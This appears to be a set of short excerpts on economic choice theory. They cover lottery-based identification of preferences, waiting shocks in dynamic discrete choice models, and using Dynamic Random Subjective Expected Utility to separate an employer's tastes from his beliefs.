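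An early choice often determines which options people have later. Suppose one primary school offers an after-school club and another doesn't. The analyst never sees how parents at the first school would choose without the club, and can't infer this from parents at the second school because they may have different tastes. A lottery for places solves the problem, because parents who wanted the first school but lost the lottery have the same tastes, on average, as those who won, and they have to choose without the club.

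Frick and colleagues also identify a problem with the many dynamic discrete choice models that add a shock to the value of every action, including waiting, even when waiting brings nothing in itself. An agent in such a model tends to decide as early as possible, even if waiting costs nothing and would bring better information. In their example, someone can consume one good now, or wait and then choose between two. A model with a shock to every action gives a higher estimate of δ there than one with shocks only to the value of the goods. The lower bound on δ from the firms that waited doesn't depend on any assumption about shocks.

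*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj 2018) adds a record of the states. Suppose an employer hires fewer people from one of two equally able groups. He may wrongly believe that they are less likely to succeed, or he may get less satisfaction when they do. His choices from many menus would reveal both his tastes and the beliefs behind each choice. The analyst can then compare those beliefs with how often the employer's hires succeeded. If his beliefs are correct, that success rate is an average of the beliefs that would have led him to hire them.
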